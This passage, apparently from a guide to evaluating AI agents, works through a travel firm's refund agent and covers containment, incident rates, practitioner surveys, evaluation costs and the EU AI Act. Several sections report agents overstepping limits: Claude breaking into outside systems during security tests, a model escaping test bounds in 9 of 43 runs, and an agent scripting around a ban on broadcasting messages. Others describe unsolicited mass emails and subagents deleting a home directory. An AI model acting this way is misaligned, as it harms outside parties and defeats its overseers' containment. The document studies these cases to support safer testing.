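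Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026) adds that access will stay off until the company verifies its security and monitoring. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. Clear instructions are worth writing, but users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so a test with perfect instructions would miss some failures.

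Instructions can also give an agent false information about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. An agent that attacks a real company's server in those conditions may be following the test's instructions.

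Testing an agent therefore requires containment, technical barriers that keep its actions inside the test even if the agent misbehaves or the tester makes a mistake. Pan and colleagues recommend isolated environments, networks that allow only approved connections, and a switch that stops the agent. Before each run, the tester should check the barrier by running a small program that tries to reach an outside address and confirming that it fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further layer, a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

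Containment is fairly simple for the travel firm. The test version of the agent needs a payment account that moves no money and an email tool that delivers only to the firm's own mailbox, and it should have no password for the live booking system. Without these safeguards, a tester who runs the €192 refund task 20 times could pay out €3,840.

Containing an agent conflicts with the purpose of an open-world evaluation, because nobody can learn how it deals with Apple's reviewers if it can't reach them. CRUX kept the agent in a virtual machine, checked its progress daily and relied on a person to approve the release, but the invented phone number still reached Apple. In AI Village, another long-running trial, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues now recommend having a second agent watch the first in real time. Holding each message to outsiders until a person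 has read it would be a stronger safeguard, and it is practical when a trial consists of a single task.

### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The number of incidents in these reports can't show that Claude is more dangerous than models whose developers have published nothing, because it depends on how much people use a system as well as on how often it fails. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Companies had to report every *disengagement*, meaning each time a car left autonomous mode. The mileages below are calculated from the published counts and rates.

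| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles driven | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 |

Waymo had almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but only a seventh as many per mile. Even the rate is an imperfect measure of safety, because a disengagement is not a crash and dangerous driving isn't counted if no one takes over.

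For agents, the equivalent of mileage could be hours of work or the number of tool calls, depending on the type of failure. Estimating how often coding agents delete live databases would require the number of sessions in which an agent had permission to delete one, which nobody publishes. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify failures but not to estimate how often they occur.

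For one recent incident, the total number of runs is known, so a rate can be calculated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security puzzle on a simulated network, the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. The rate applies only to that puzzle and those conditions. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which it no longer does as standard, and the safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally released models were off.

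A large denominator can also make an incident rate misleading. After the four earlier incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million logs and found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million is less than one in a hundred million, but an automatic first scan had found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the logs. An agent that can't reach the internet can't break into anyone's server, so the other 472 million logs provide almost no evidence about whether an agent with access would.

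The number of incidents reported also depends on how thoroughly a company searches, and a company that never searched would report none. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 logs, found three of the four incidents. The fourth dated from January 2026 and came to light only in August, when staff were gathering logs to share with METR.

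## How organisations evaluate their agents now, and the skills it takes

Few organisations could search 481 million logs. Most of the methods described so far come from AI developers, government institutes and universities, which employ people to test agents. Organisations that use agents in their daily work tend to use a simpler method, having a person look at what the agent produced.

### What teams with working agents do

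The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. The teams' agents handle work such as insurance approvals, staff questions and faults in cloud services. Of the survey responses, 86 were about systems in production or in a pilot. Respondents could choose several answers. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

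| How the team checks its agent | Share | Respondents out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 74% | 23 |
| A model judge | 52% | 16 |
| Rules written in code | 42% | 13 |

Only 31 of the 86 answered this question. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true share using human checks could be between 57% and 86%. Only three more respondents used model judges than used rules. According to the paper's abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but a team that ticked all three boxes may depend mostly on its rules. It is safer to conclude that most of these teams use human checks and seldom replace them with automatic methods. Of the 16 respondents who used a model judge, 12 also had people check the outputs.

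"Human checking" also covers two kinds of work. In some teams, experts help to build tests and judge the agent's answers during development. In others, experts approve the agent's proposed actions before they are taken, as when engineers carry out repairs that an agent recommends. Approval can prevent harm, but it shows how often the agent is wrong only if someone counts the corrections.

The interviewed teams that used model judges had the judge score its confidence in each output. Experts then reviewed the outputs with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. Without the random sample, they would miss the mistakes that the judge was confident about.

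Comparison with the old way of working is less common. In the survey, 39% of respondents had compared their agent with the software or staff it was meant to replace, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. One team's agent had replaced a mix of software and human steps in a personnel department, and that process had never had a single error rate to compare against. The travel firm can make the comparison by checking a sample of last year's refunds. If its staff got 3% of them wrong, an agent that gets 2% wrong is an improvement.

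### Why most of the interviewed teams had no test set

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, which the paper defines as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the agent. They lacked benchmarks more because of the nature of their work than because they were indifferent to testing.

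Regulated fields have little public data, so a team has to collect its own cases and have experts label them, which took months in some projects. Other agents differ from one client to the next. One company that automates phone and message conversations gives each client its own tools and local style of speech, so a test written for one client is of little use for another. Mistakes can also take a long time to discover. An error by an AI agent in insurance may go unnoticed until the insurer loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed. Coding agents are an exception because compiling a program and running its tests gives a result within minutes.

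Of the five teams that did have a benchmark, one built its set from scratch with expert labels. The other four started more cheaply by adapting material they already had, such as old test cases, logs and support tickets. Teams in several fields began with a small set of questions and agreed answers, then added real cases after an expert had reviewed them.

The travel firm faces few of the usual obstacles. Its staff can work out the right refund from the policy in a few minutes, and its records contain about 2,000 past cases a year. If the firm has no test set, it probably hasn't given anyone time to build one.

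### Restriction in place of measurement

A team that can't measure how often its agent fails can still limit the damage when it fails. In the survey, 68% of the 60 respondents who answered had agents that run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% had agents that run fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical need, then identifies risks, with some freedom within each stage.

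The teams restricted permissions too. Six let their agents read data but not change it. Three kept agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the system). In one of these, the agent rewrites and tests code, then other software verifies and merges it. Another team put a layer of simplified tools between the agent and the live system. One gave the agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around those restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

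A step limit lets a person see the result before the agent builds another fifty steps on it, though it doesn't make the agent accurate. It also creates ongoing work. If the travel firm's staff took three minutes to approve each refund, they would spend 100 hours a year on approvals.

That work could produce the missing measurements. If the firm records every proposal, whether staff changed it and why, it will have 2,000 labelled cases after a year of approvals. The labels will somewhat overstate the agent's accuracy, since people who see a plausible figure tend to accept it. For one case in ten, the firm could hide the agent's figure and have a member of staff calculate the refund independently.

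Restrictions on agents may not last. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, three quarters of them at large technology companies. Some described teams that knew the dangers but avoided safeguards that would slow the agent down. One production agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a ban on broadcasting messages. In another incident, an agent started several thousand subagents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. In a follow-up survey of 80 practitioners, about 81% rated limits enforced outside the prompt as effective.

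### The teams that nobody interviewed

*Measuring Agents in Production* covers teams that deployed their agents. It can't show that restricting the agents led to success, because teams whose projects failed may have used the same limits. If 68% of abandoned agents also ran at most ten steps, the published figure would be the same even though the limit had made no difference to whether an agent was deployed.

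When the study's sample includes prototypes and research systems, agents run for more steps before a person intervenes. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that teams tighten control as they approach deployment, but it could also be that the loosely controlled prototypes never get deployed. Following the same projects over time would distinguish between the two explanations.

The sample is also narrow because the researchers recruited through their professional networks and events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and 15 of the 20 interviewed organisations were late-stage or mature companies. The models dated from 2025 and included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed rates for the whole industry.

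### Start-ups, and surveys from 2026

The closest evidence on small companies comes from an appendix to a benchmark paper, *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of AI product companies in a start-up accelerator. Of the 50 companies invited, 27 replied, in December 2025 and January 2026. Again, the counts are calculated from percentages.

| Answer | Companies out of 27 |
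|---|---|
| Developers test the product as a side task | 19 |
| The company has dedicated testers | 5 |
| The company relies entirely on users' feedback after release | 3 |
| The company has no explicit criteria for evaluation | 7 |
| The company inspects a few model examples by hand and does nothing else | 9 |
| The company has a structured test set with automatic grading | 3 |
| The company has low or no confidence that an update improves the product | 19 |

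The last row matters most for a small firm, because a provider can't avoid updates. Most of these companies have no reliable way to tell whether changing a prompt or a model improved the product. The paper describes the companies by stage of development, not by number of staff. It also promotes a method for building tests, so there is some incentive to show a need for one. Still, the companies' answers are specific enough to be informative, and they are consistent with the larger study.

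Larger organisations can have these problems too. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, six of them in organisations with at most 50 staff. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, so at least 11 of the 13 from larger organisations did.

Commercial surveys give higher figures for testing. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports that 52.4% of organisations run tests on a fixed set before release and 37.3% evaluate agents in use. Among respondents with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation. LangChain sells tools for this work, and its respondents may be more interested in testing than most. Its question is also broader than the one in the interviews, since a team that ran only ten old questions before each release could answer yes.

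VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers 157 companies with at least 100 employees. Half had released an agent that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer. This is likely even for a well-tested agent, since one that gets 99% of cases right has a 95% chance of failing at least one of its first 300 customers. It is more worrying that 34% of the companies already let low-risk agents go into use without any human check, and another 33% were preparing to allow it within a year, while only about a quarter checked the quality of live output in real time. If this is typical, companies are removing the human check that teams relied on in 2025 before they have anything to replace it.

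### Is informal testing a failure?

Twelve of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed begin with "vibe checks", trying the product and forming an impression. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that these checks are a necessary response to systems whose output varies and often has no single right answer, whereas earlier research treated them as a stopgap until better metrics arrive. They also argue that researchers should help people do the checks more systematically.

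One participant, a designer in an organisation of fewer than five people, was building a creative writing assistant. She ran the same kind of prompt for many characters, read the replies aloud, and entered a mark out of ten for each in a large spreadsheet. The marks were subjective, but they let her compare prompts and find the weak ones. Another participant looked for the reasons behind his own reactions and wrote them down as criteria.

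Reading a few of an agent's outputs can help an organisation decide what to measure. Someone at a travel firm who reads ten of the agent's emails may notice that they sound cold, which a database check would not reveal. But a sample that small is a poor basis for estimating how often something goes wrong, because ten correct refunds in a row are weak evidence of a low error rate.

### How much time it takes

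Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, spent 60–80% of development time in their own projects on evaluation and error analysis, according to Willison (2025) in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*. They spent most of that time understanding failures and less of it building automatic checks.

These figures are estimates by people who charge for teaching the subject, and they include work that other teams would call debugging. They are also shares, so they can rise even when nobody does more testing. Suppose a team spends ten days writing an agent and 15 days evaluating it, so evaluation takes 60% of the time. If coding agents halve the writing to five days, the share rises to 75%. This is already happening to some extent, since 16 of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed said they now build faster.

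Even so, other accounts support this. Several of those 20 described evaluation as the hardest and most resource-intensive part of building an agent. One complained that people spend a great deal of time on the test environment, but others see only a dataset and a score. Anthropic says that the company Bolt took three months to build an evaluation system for an agent that already had many users. It also claims that teams with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while others need weeks. Anthropic benefits when customers switch to its newer models, but the reasoning is sound because a saved test set takes little effort to run again.

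Expert time is the hardest to find. Participants in van der Maden and colleagues' study reported that specialists were expensive to recruit and that coworkers found rating outputs boring. In the study of failed multi-agent runs described earlier, experts needed about 70 minutes per log. Processing a refund takes far fewer steps, so reading the log should take minutes.

### Six jobs

A sound evaluation involves at least six jobs. They needn't mean six people, and several take only a few days a year.

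| Job | Work on the refund agent | Who might do it at the travel firm |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Decides which refund is right in each case | The employee who handles refunds now |
| Environment engineer | Builds the copy of the database and the payment account that moves no money | The developer who set up the agent |
| Statistician | Chooses the number of tasks and trials, and the pass mark | An outside adviser, for a day or two |
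| Log reader | Finds out why trials passed or failed | The refund employee, with the developer |
| Security tester | Tries to make the agent misuse its tools | Somebody who didn't build the agent |
| Release authority | Delays the launch or switches the agent off | The owner |

The **domain expert** has to turn a vague idea of good work into verdicts. Anthropic says two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a good task. For example, a customer might cancel at 11 p.m., seven days before she arrives. If one employee counts that as a week's notice and another doesn't, neither the task nor the policy is ready. Disagreement can go deeper in larger companies. One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study called a meeting about evaluation and discovered that the product managers and the AI engineers had been discussing different things.

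Domain experts don't have to program to write test tasks. Anthropic found that it worked best for a dedicated team to own the testing software while domain experts and product staff wrote most of the tasks. It also encourages salespeople and customer managers to contribute tasks with a coding agent's help.

The **environment engineer** makes sure that each trial starts from the same state and that the tested agent is the one customers will use. The **statistician** is needed because scores vary even when the setup doesn't change. A participant in Lyu and colleagues' study ran the same model in the same scaffold twice, got different scores, and couldn't tell whether a failure came from chance or from a flaw in the design. The formulas given earlier cover most of the statistics a small firm needs, but somebody has to apply them before the trials start.

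The **log reader** traces a score to its cause so that the problem can be fixed. Van der Maden and colleagues use the term "results-actionability gap" for having results without knowing what to change. One of their participants pointed out that a score of 4.6 out of ten does little to help improve a product if nobody knows what caused it. Another had to write a separate set of tests to find out which of six interacting parts was responsible. A log reader therefore needs to know the work well enough to see that a refund is wrong, and needs enough access to the system to change one part and rerun the trial. In a small firm, the quickest way to get both may be for two people to read the logs together.

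The **security tester** needs to think differently, because the aim is to find what the designers overlooked. The **release authority** needs the power to act on bad results. One participant, at a company with over 500 employees, asked whether the company would withdraw its product if too few answers were supported by the source documents, and nobody replied. Another participant described teams that heard about problems late in development and released the product anyway.

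### Which jobs one person can hold

The surveys show who does this work, but they don't compare results across teams that divide it differently. The following is therefore a judgement about which mistakes each way of dividing the work would hide.

The refund employee can write tasks and read logs, because both depend on the same knowledge. If the employee misreads the policy, the mistake could carry over into the answer key and then into the verdicts on the logs. A colleague who works through a sample of tasks without seeing the answers would probably catch it.

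The same developer can build both the agent and its test environment, as most of the start-ups' developers presumably do. Lyu and colleagues found that these roles are merging, and one of their participants trains models, builds the agent and writes both the front end and the back end of the software. But a developer who assumes that dates put the month first may write test data with the same assumption, and the tests would then miss the error. The firm can reduce this risk by drawing tasks at random from real requests instead of having the developer invent them. It should be equally careful when one model writes the agent's instructions, the test tasks and the verdicts.

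In security testing, the developer can run the permission tests described earlier, because the correct response to each request is known in advance, but someone else should look for new attacks. People who built a defence have already considered the attacks they can think of, and CAISI's team got much further with new attacks than with known ones. A firm that can't pay for such a search should limit the agent's permissions so that it could bear the damage from a successful attack.

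Whoever decides on the release should be under as little pressure as possible to meet the deadline. In a company with several departments, that can be somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. A firm with a dozen staff has no such person, since the owner pays for the agent and wants the savings. But before testing starts, the owner can write down which results would stop the launch, such as any payment to the wrong card or more than two wrong amounts in 100 different tasks. The employee who answers complaints should be able to switch off automatic refunds without asking anyone.

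## What an evaluation costs

The travel firm's evaluation will take up its employees' time, and every trial will add to its bill for the model. The total cost is a sum:

total = tasks × trials × conditions × (agent cost + grading cost) + building the environment + writing tasks + reading logs + repeating the work after changes

Agent cost and grading cost are per trial. A condition is one version of the test, such as ordinary requests, reworded requests or failing tools. Because the numbers of tasks, conditions and trials per task are multiplied together, even a modest test can run to thousands of trials. The other terms are mostly wages, which published figures usually leave out.

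### From tokens to the price of a trial

Model developers charge by the *token*, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Agents read a great deal, because the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step. Many developers therefore offer *caching*, storing text the model has already processed and charging less for reading it again. Liu and colleagues count four kinds of token (new input, output, cache reads and cache writes), multiply each count by its price, and add the results.

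Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Suppose the refund agent runs on this model and calls it ten times in a trial. The first call sends 6,000 tokens, each later call sends 1,000 more than the one before, and each reply is 500 tokens long. The ten calls send 105,000 tokens, but only 15,000 of them are new. The trial costs $1.04 without caching and about $0.34 with it, ignoring a small surcharge for storing text in the cache.

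Grading by checking a database costs almost nothing, but grading with a model judge can cost more than running the agent, because the judge has to read what the agent produced. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) breaks down the cost of PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Running an agent based on OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. Grading with the smaller o3-mini adds $66 per paper, and the whole evaluation comes to about $9,500. Grading with o1 would cost about $830 per paper, about twice as much as running the agent.

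### What public evaluations have cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent $40,000 on 21,730 trials, an average of $1.84 each, but the cost varied widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the costs of individual runs from the leaderboard, where a run is one agent attempting every task in a benchmark. The lowest prices below come from Hugging Face's April 2026 figures for the same leaderboard.

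| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest run | Median run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 50 | $0.31 | $22 | $180 |
| SciCode | 65 | $0.12 | $67 | $625 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $2 | $66 | $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified, small version | 50 | $4 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $5 | $276 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | 165 | $7.80 | $140 | $2,829 |

The $2,829 run cost about $17 per question, before any discount for caching. On the small version of SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as their entire study.

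Hugging Face also cites a $22,000 study by Exgentic, which found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. Hugging Face attributes the difference to the choice of scaffold. But the costs of the three coding scaffolds that Liu and Han compared differed at most fourfold, so a 33-fold difference is probably unusual for mature products.

Some tests also require expensive hardware. In MLE-bench, agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions and have 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. One attempt at all of them takes 1,800 processor hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour, and fees for using the model bring the total to roughly $5,500.

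Most of these prices cover a single trial per task, which can't show how consistent an agent is. Running eight trials per task would have brought the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000. If repeated trials were as closely correlated as GPT-5.5's were on E-Bench, spending eight times as much would have given only about 1.6 times as much information about how an agent would perform on new tasks.

### Paying more for the same accuracy

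On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites, Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold succeeded 40% of the time and cost $1,577 to evaluate. GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold succeeded 42% of the time and cost $171. Chance could easily explain the two-point difference in accuracy but not the ninefold difference in cost. Each success cost about $13 with the first agent and $1.36 with the second.

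Kapoor and colleagues compared agents by plotting a *cost-accuracy frontier*, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of spending. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it most often, in seven of the nine. A very cheap model can be on the frontier even if it fails most of the time, so being there is not necessarily a reason to choose it.

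On six of the nine benchmarks, runs that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. Price per token was a poorer guide to accuracy. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the team measured spending in tokens, but for only one when it measured spending in dollars.

The travel firm should compare the cost of running an agent with the cost of its mistakes. At 2,000 refunds a year, an agent that costs 30 cents more per refund adds $600 a year. If it also handles one more refund in every hundred correctly, it prevents 20 errors a year. The more expensive agent is worth the extra cost if an average error costs the firm more than $30.

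### Why published prices go out of date

The leaderboard's study used token prices from 24 September 2025, when Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2, a far more capable model, costs about half as much per token as Opus 4.1 did then. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Prices for a given level of performance can fall within weeks. On 17 July 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of Claude Fable 5 on its index and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. A week later, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported that another new model matched Fable 5 at 26% less per task.

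Evaluations don't always get cheaper when token prices fall, because newer models can take on longer tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model, at its highest effort setting, cost $17.79 per task on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects.

Which model is cheapest also depends on the task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the June 2026 costs of running three leading models in the same scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive on SWE-bench Verified, at $935 for all 500 tasks, but the cheapest on Commit0, another coding benchmark, where it cost $64, compared with $300 for GPT-5.5 and $674 for the Claude model. A firm therefore has to measure the cost on its own tasks. If testers publish token counts as well as costs, readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

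### Choosing fewer tasks

To save money, Ndzomga drops tasks that reveal little about which agent is better, such as those that every agent passes or every agent fails. In the statistical model behind the method, the information from one result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, which is highest when *p* is one half. Ndzomga therefore keeps only tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70% among earlier agents.

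On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which cuts the cost of a run by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face puts the factor at 2 to 3.5. Reducing the τ-bench airline tasks from 50 to 28 saves about $10 per agent, and reducing the Online Mind2Web tasks from 300 to 95 saves about $190.

Much larger savings are possible with static tests, in which a model answers separate questions. Researchers cut the computation needed to run HELM, a large collection of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. Static tests often have thousands of short questions, many of them redundant. Agent benchmarks usually have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each task kept in a reduced set still takes many steps.

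The smaller sets of tasks preserved rankings well. The average correlation with the full ranking ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 across the seven benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order. The smaller sets were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score, especially for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. The method also requires full results from about five to ten earlier agents, and it doesn't work on benchmarks with few tasks of medium difficulty, such as SciCode, which had only four among its 65.

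The travel firm has no such history, and it wants to know how often refunds go wrong, not which agent ranks higher. Easy refunds are probably most of its work, so dropping them would give a misleading error rate. If it needs to save money, it should choose tasks at random from its usual mix. In Ndzomga's tests, random selection was less reliable for ranking agents, but it gives the right success rate on average.

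### Stopping early, screening and sharing

A tester can also shorten each trial by predicting its result while the agent is still working. Shi and colleagues' EarlyEval does this with two small classifiers trained on the logs of earlier agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. After each step, each classifier gives a confidence score based on signs such as repeated actions, error messages and, where available, similarity to the known solution. If either score passes a set threshold, the software stops the trial and records the predicted result. In one 45-step trial, the agent made the correct change at step 23 and used the remaining steps to test it.

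At the recommended thresholds on three benchmarks, this saved 13% to 26% of steps and changed agents' success rates by one to two percentage points on average. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of trials and predicted 95% of those correctly. A lower threshold saved 63% of steps but changed success rates by an average of 4.1 points.

The predictions are accurate enough for comparing agents that fail 30% of the time, but not for finding rare failures. If 35% of trials are predicted and 5% of those predictions are wrong, about 1.7% of all results are wrong, which could hide a true failure rate of 1%. A stopped trial also can't show what the agent would have done next. For example, a refund agent stopped after paying the right amount might have gone on to cancel the wrong booking.

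*Screening* means giving every candidate a cheap test and running the full evaluation only on the best. Suppose the travel firm is considering four agents, and the trials for a full evaluation cost $1,440 per agent. Fully evaluating all four would cost $5,760. Running each agent once on 20 tasks at $0.60 per trial would cost $48, and evaluating the best two in full would bring the total to $2,928. However, a good agent may do badly in the short test by chance. An agent with a 90% success rate has about a 13% chance of scoring lower on 20 tasks than one with an 80% success rate, if their results are independent. The firm should use screening to eliminate agents that are clearly worse, and keep those with similar scores.

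The screening test can also be a simpler version of the task. PaperBench has a version that costs about $4,200, in which agents write the code for an experiment but nobody runs it. If an agent does badly on this version, the full $9,500 evaluation is probably not worth running. Code that scores well may still fail to reproduce the paper's results.

Testers can also save money by reusing one another's results. According to Hugging Face, developers, universities, auditors and journalists pay separately for overlapping evaluations because most publications give only a final score. If testers published their results for every task, others could build on them, as Ndzomga did with the leaderboard's data. Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. This is doubtful for agent benchmarks, because using results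 twice would halve the cost, and choosing tasks of middling difficulty already saves about as much.

The travel firm can't use another company's score in place of its own trials, but it may be able to reuse tasks and software. Ghosh (2026) argues in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that such reuse leaves builders more time to apply domain expertise and check that the test is valid.

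### A budget for the refund agent

Every input in this budget is an assumption. The three conditions are ordinary requests, reworded requests and failing tools.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running and grading trials | 100 tasks × 8 trials × 3 conditions, at $0.60 each | $1,440 |
| Building the environment | 40 hours at $60 | $2,400 |
| Writing tasks | 100 hours at $60 | $6,000 |
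| Reading logs | 200 logs at 10 minutes each, at $60 an hour | $2,000 |
| Total | | $11,840 |

The $0.60 is somewhat more than Ndzomga's median cost of $0.44 per task on τ-bench's airline tasks. The 40 hours equal one person-week, which is how long Kapoor and colleagues say it could take to set up a single benchmark before they built their evaluation harness. An hour per task allows for drafting the task, running an agent on it and rewriting any ambiguous instructions. The budget excludes fees for outside assessors.

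Labour accounts for 88% of the total. The firm would save $3,000 if it could write tasks in half the time, for instance by adapting past requests, compared with $720 if the model's price halved. Writing fewer tasks or skipping the logs would be a mistaken way to economise on trials.

Because a task costs so much more than a trial, it makes sense to run each task several times. Suppose the firm wants the most precise estimate of its agent's success rate for a given budget. If *ρ* is the correlation between two trials on the same task, the best number of trials per task is

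√[(cost of writing a task / cost of a trial) × (1 − *ρ*) / *ρ*]

With $60 per task, $0.60 per trial and GPT-5.5's *ρ* of 0.58 from E-Bench, the best number of trials per task is between eight and nine. If each extra trial has to run in all three conditions, it costs $1.80, and the best number falls to about five. The firm might still prefer eight to see how consistent the agent is, since three more trials in one condition add only $1.80 per task.

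### When the model costs more than the people

The firm pays for most of the labour only once, because it can reuse the tasks and environment when it changes the model or the instructions. A repeat evaluation would cost $1,440 for trials and, if somebody reads 50 logs, $500 for labour. At that rate, total spending on trials would exceed total spending on labour at the eleventh evaluation. A smaller test of 20 tasks, run every night, costs $12 a night, or $4,380 a year.

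Developers reach that point much sooner because they test constantly. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a method in which software repeatedly modifies a coding agent and tests the new versions. It reports that a full run on SWE-bench costs about $13,000, mostly for benchmark trials. Testing on 60 tasks costs about $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $120 with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Longer tasks can also make the model cost more than the people. If the labour in the budget stayed the same, this would happen above $4.33 per trial. At $17.79, the cost of running an AA-Briefcase task with Opus 5, the 2,400 trials would cost about $42,700. But long tasks usually take longer to write. FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, which would cost more than $2,400 at $60 an hour. Running such a task 24 times at $17.79 would cost $427, so writing it would cost more than running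 it in the first five evaluations.

Using a public benchmark shifts the balance of costs from labour to running the model, because somebody else has already written the tasks. This is one reason researchers focus on model costs when they discuss the expense of evaluations, even though a firm that tests its own agent may spend far more on labour.

### Ranking frontier models is a different job

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the nine evaluations behind its index in November 2026. They cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and each model makes one to five attempts at each question, for a total of 6,252 attempts. The Decoder reports that a full run of an earlier version cost $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8. These totals may not be comparable with later ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its cost reports in June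 to show the effect of cached input.

A ranking has to cover many kinds of work and distinguish between models that are only a few points apart. Its publisher also has to run all the tests again for each new model. The travel firm only needs to know whether one agent handles refunds well enough, so all 2,400 of its trials can test refunds. The firm can read the ranking for free when deciding which models to try.

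Hugging Face argues that the cost of such evaluations has become a barrier to accountability, because universities, journalists and public institutes can't afford to check developers' claims. It estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost over $150,000. Even the Holistic Agent Leaderboard relied partly on credits from OpenAI, whose models it was testing. The concern is justified for comparisons of leading models, but the travel firm's obstacle is staff time. Writing its 100 tasks would take the refund employee two and a half weeks, during which somebody else would have to handle refunds.

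## What smaller deployers must assess and what they are able to see

No law requires the travel firm to write 100 test tasks. The main duties in the EU's AI Act and Colorado's new law on automated decisions apply to systems used for purposes such as hiring, lending and insurance, and neither law lists refund agents among them. But the firm is still responsible for the agent's mistakes, and if it bought the agent from a software company, it may be unable to find out why they happen.

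### Who owes what under the AI Act

Most of the Act's duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit or access to public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as lifts, that are covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I.

Suppose the travel firm also buys an agent that ranks job applicants. This is a high-risk use, and the Act divides the work as follows:

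| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Tests the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | Follows the instructions, and supplies suitable input data where it controls the data |
| Information | Writes technical documentation, and instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks | Tells staff and applicants that it uses the system |
| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can supervise and stop it | Assigns supervisors with the competence, training and authority to do so |
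| Records | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| During use | Collects evidence of performance, corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Monitors the system, suspends it if it seems dangerous and reports serious incidents |

Only the provider has to test the system. A deployer can comply by following the instructions, supervising the system and monitoring it, without running any test tasks. The provider of a hiring system can also carry out the required conformity assessment itself, so possibly nobody outside the provider has tested the system.

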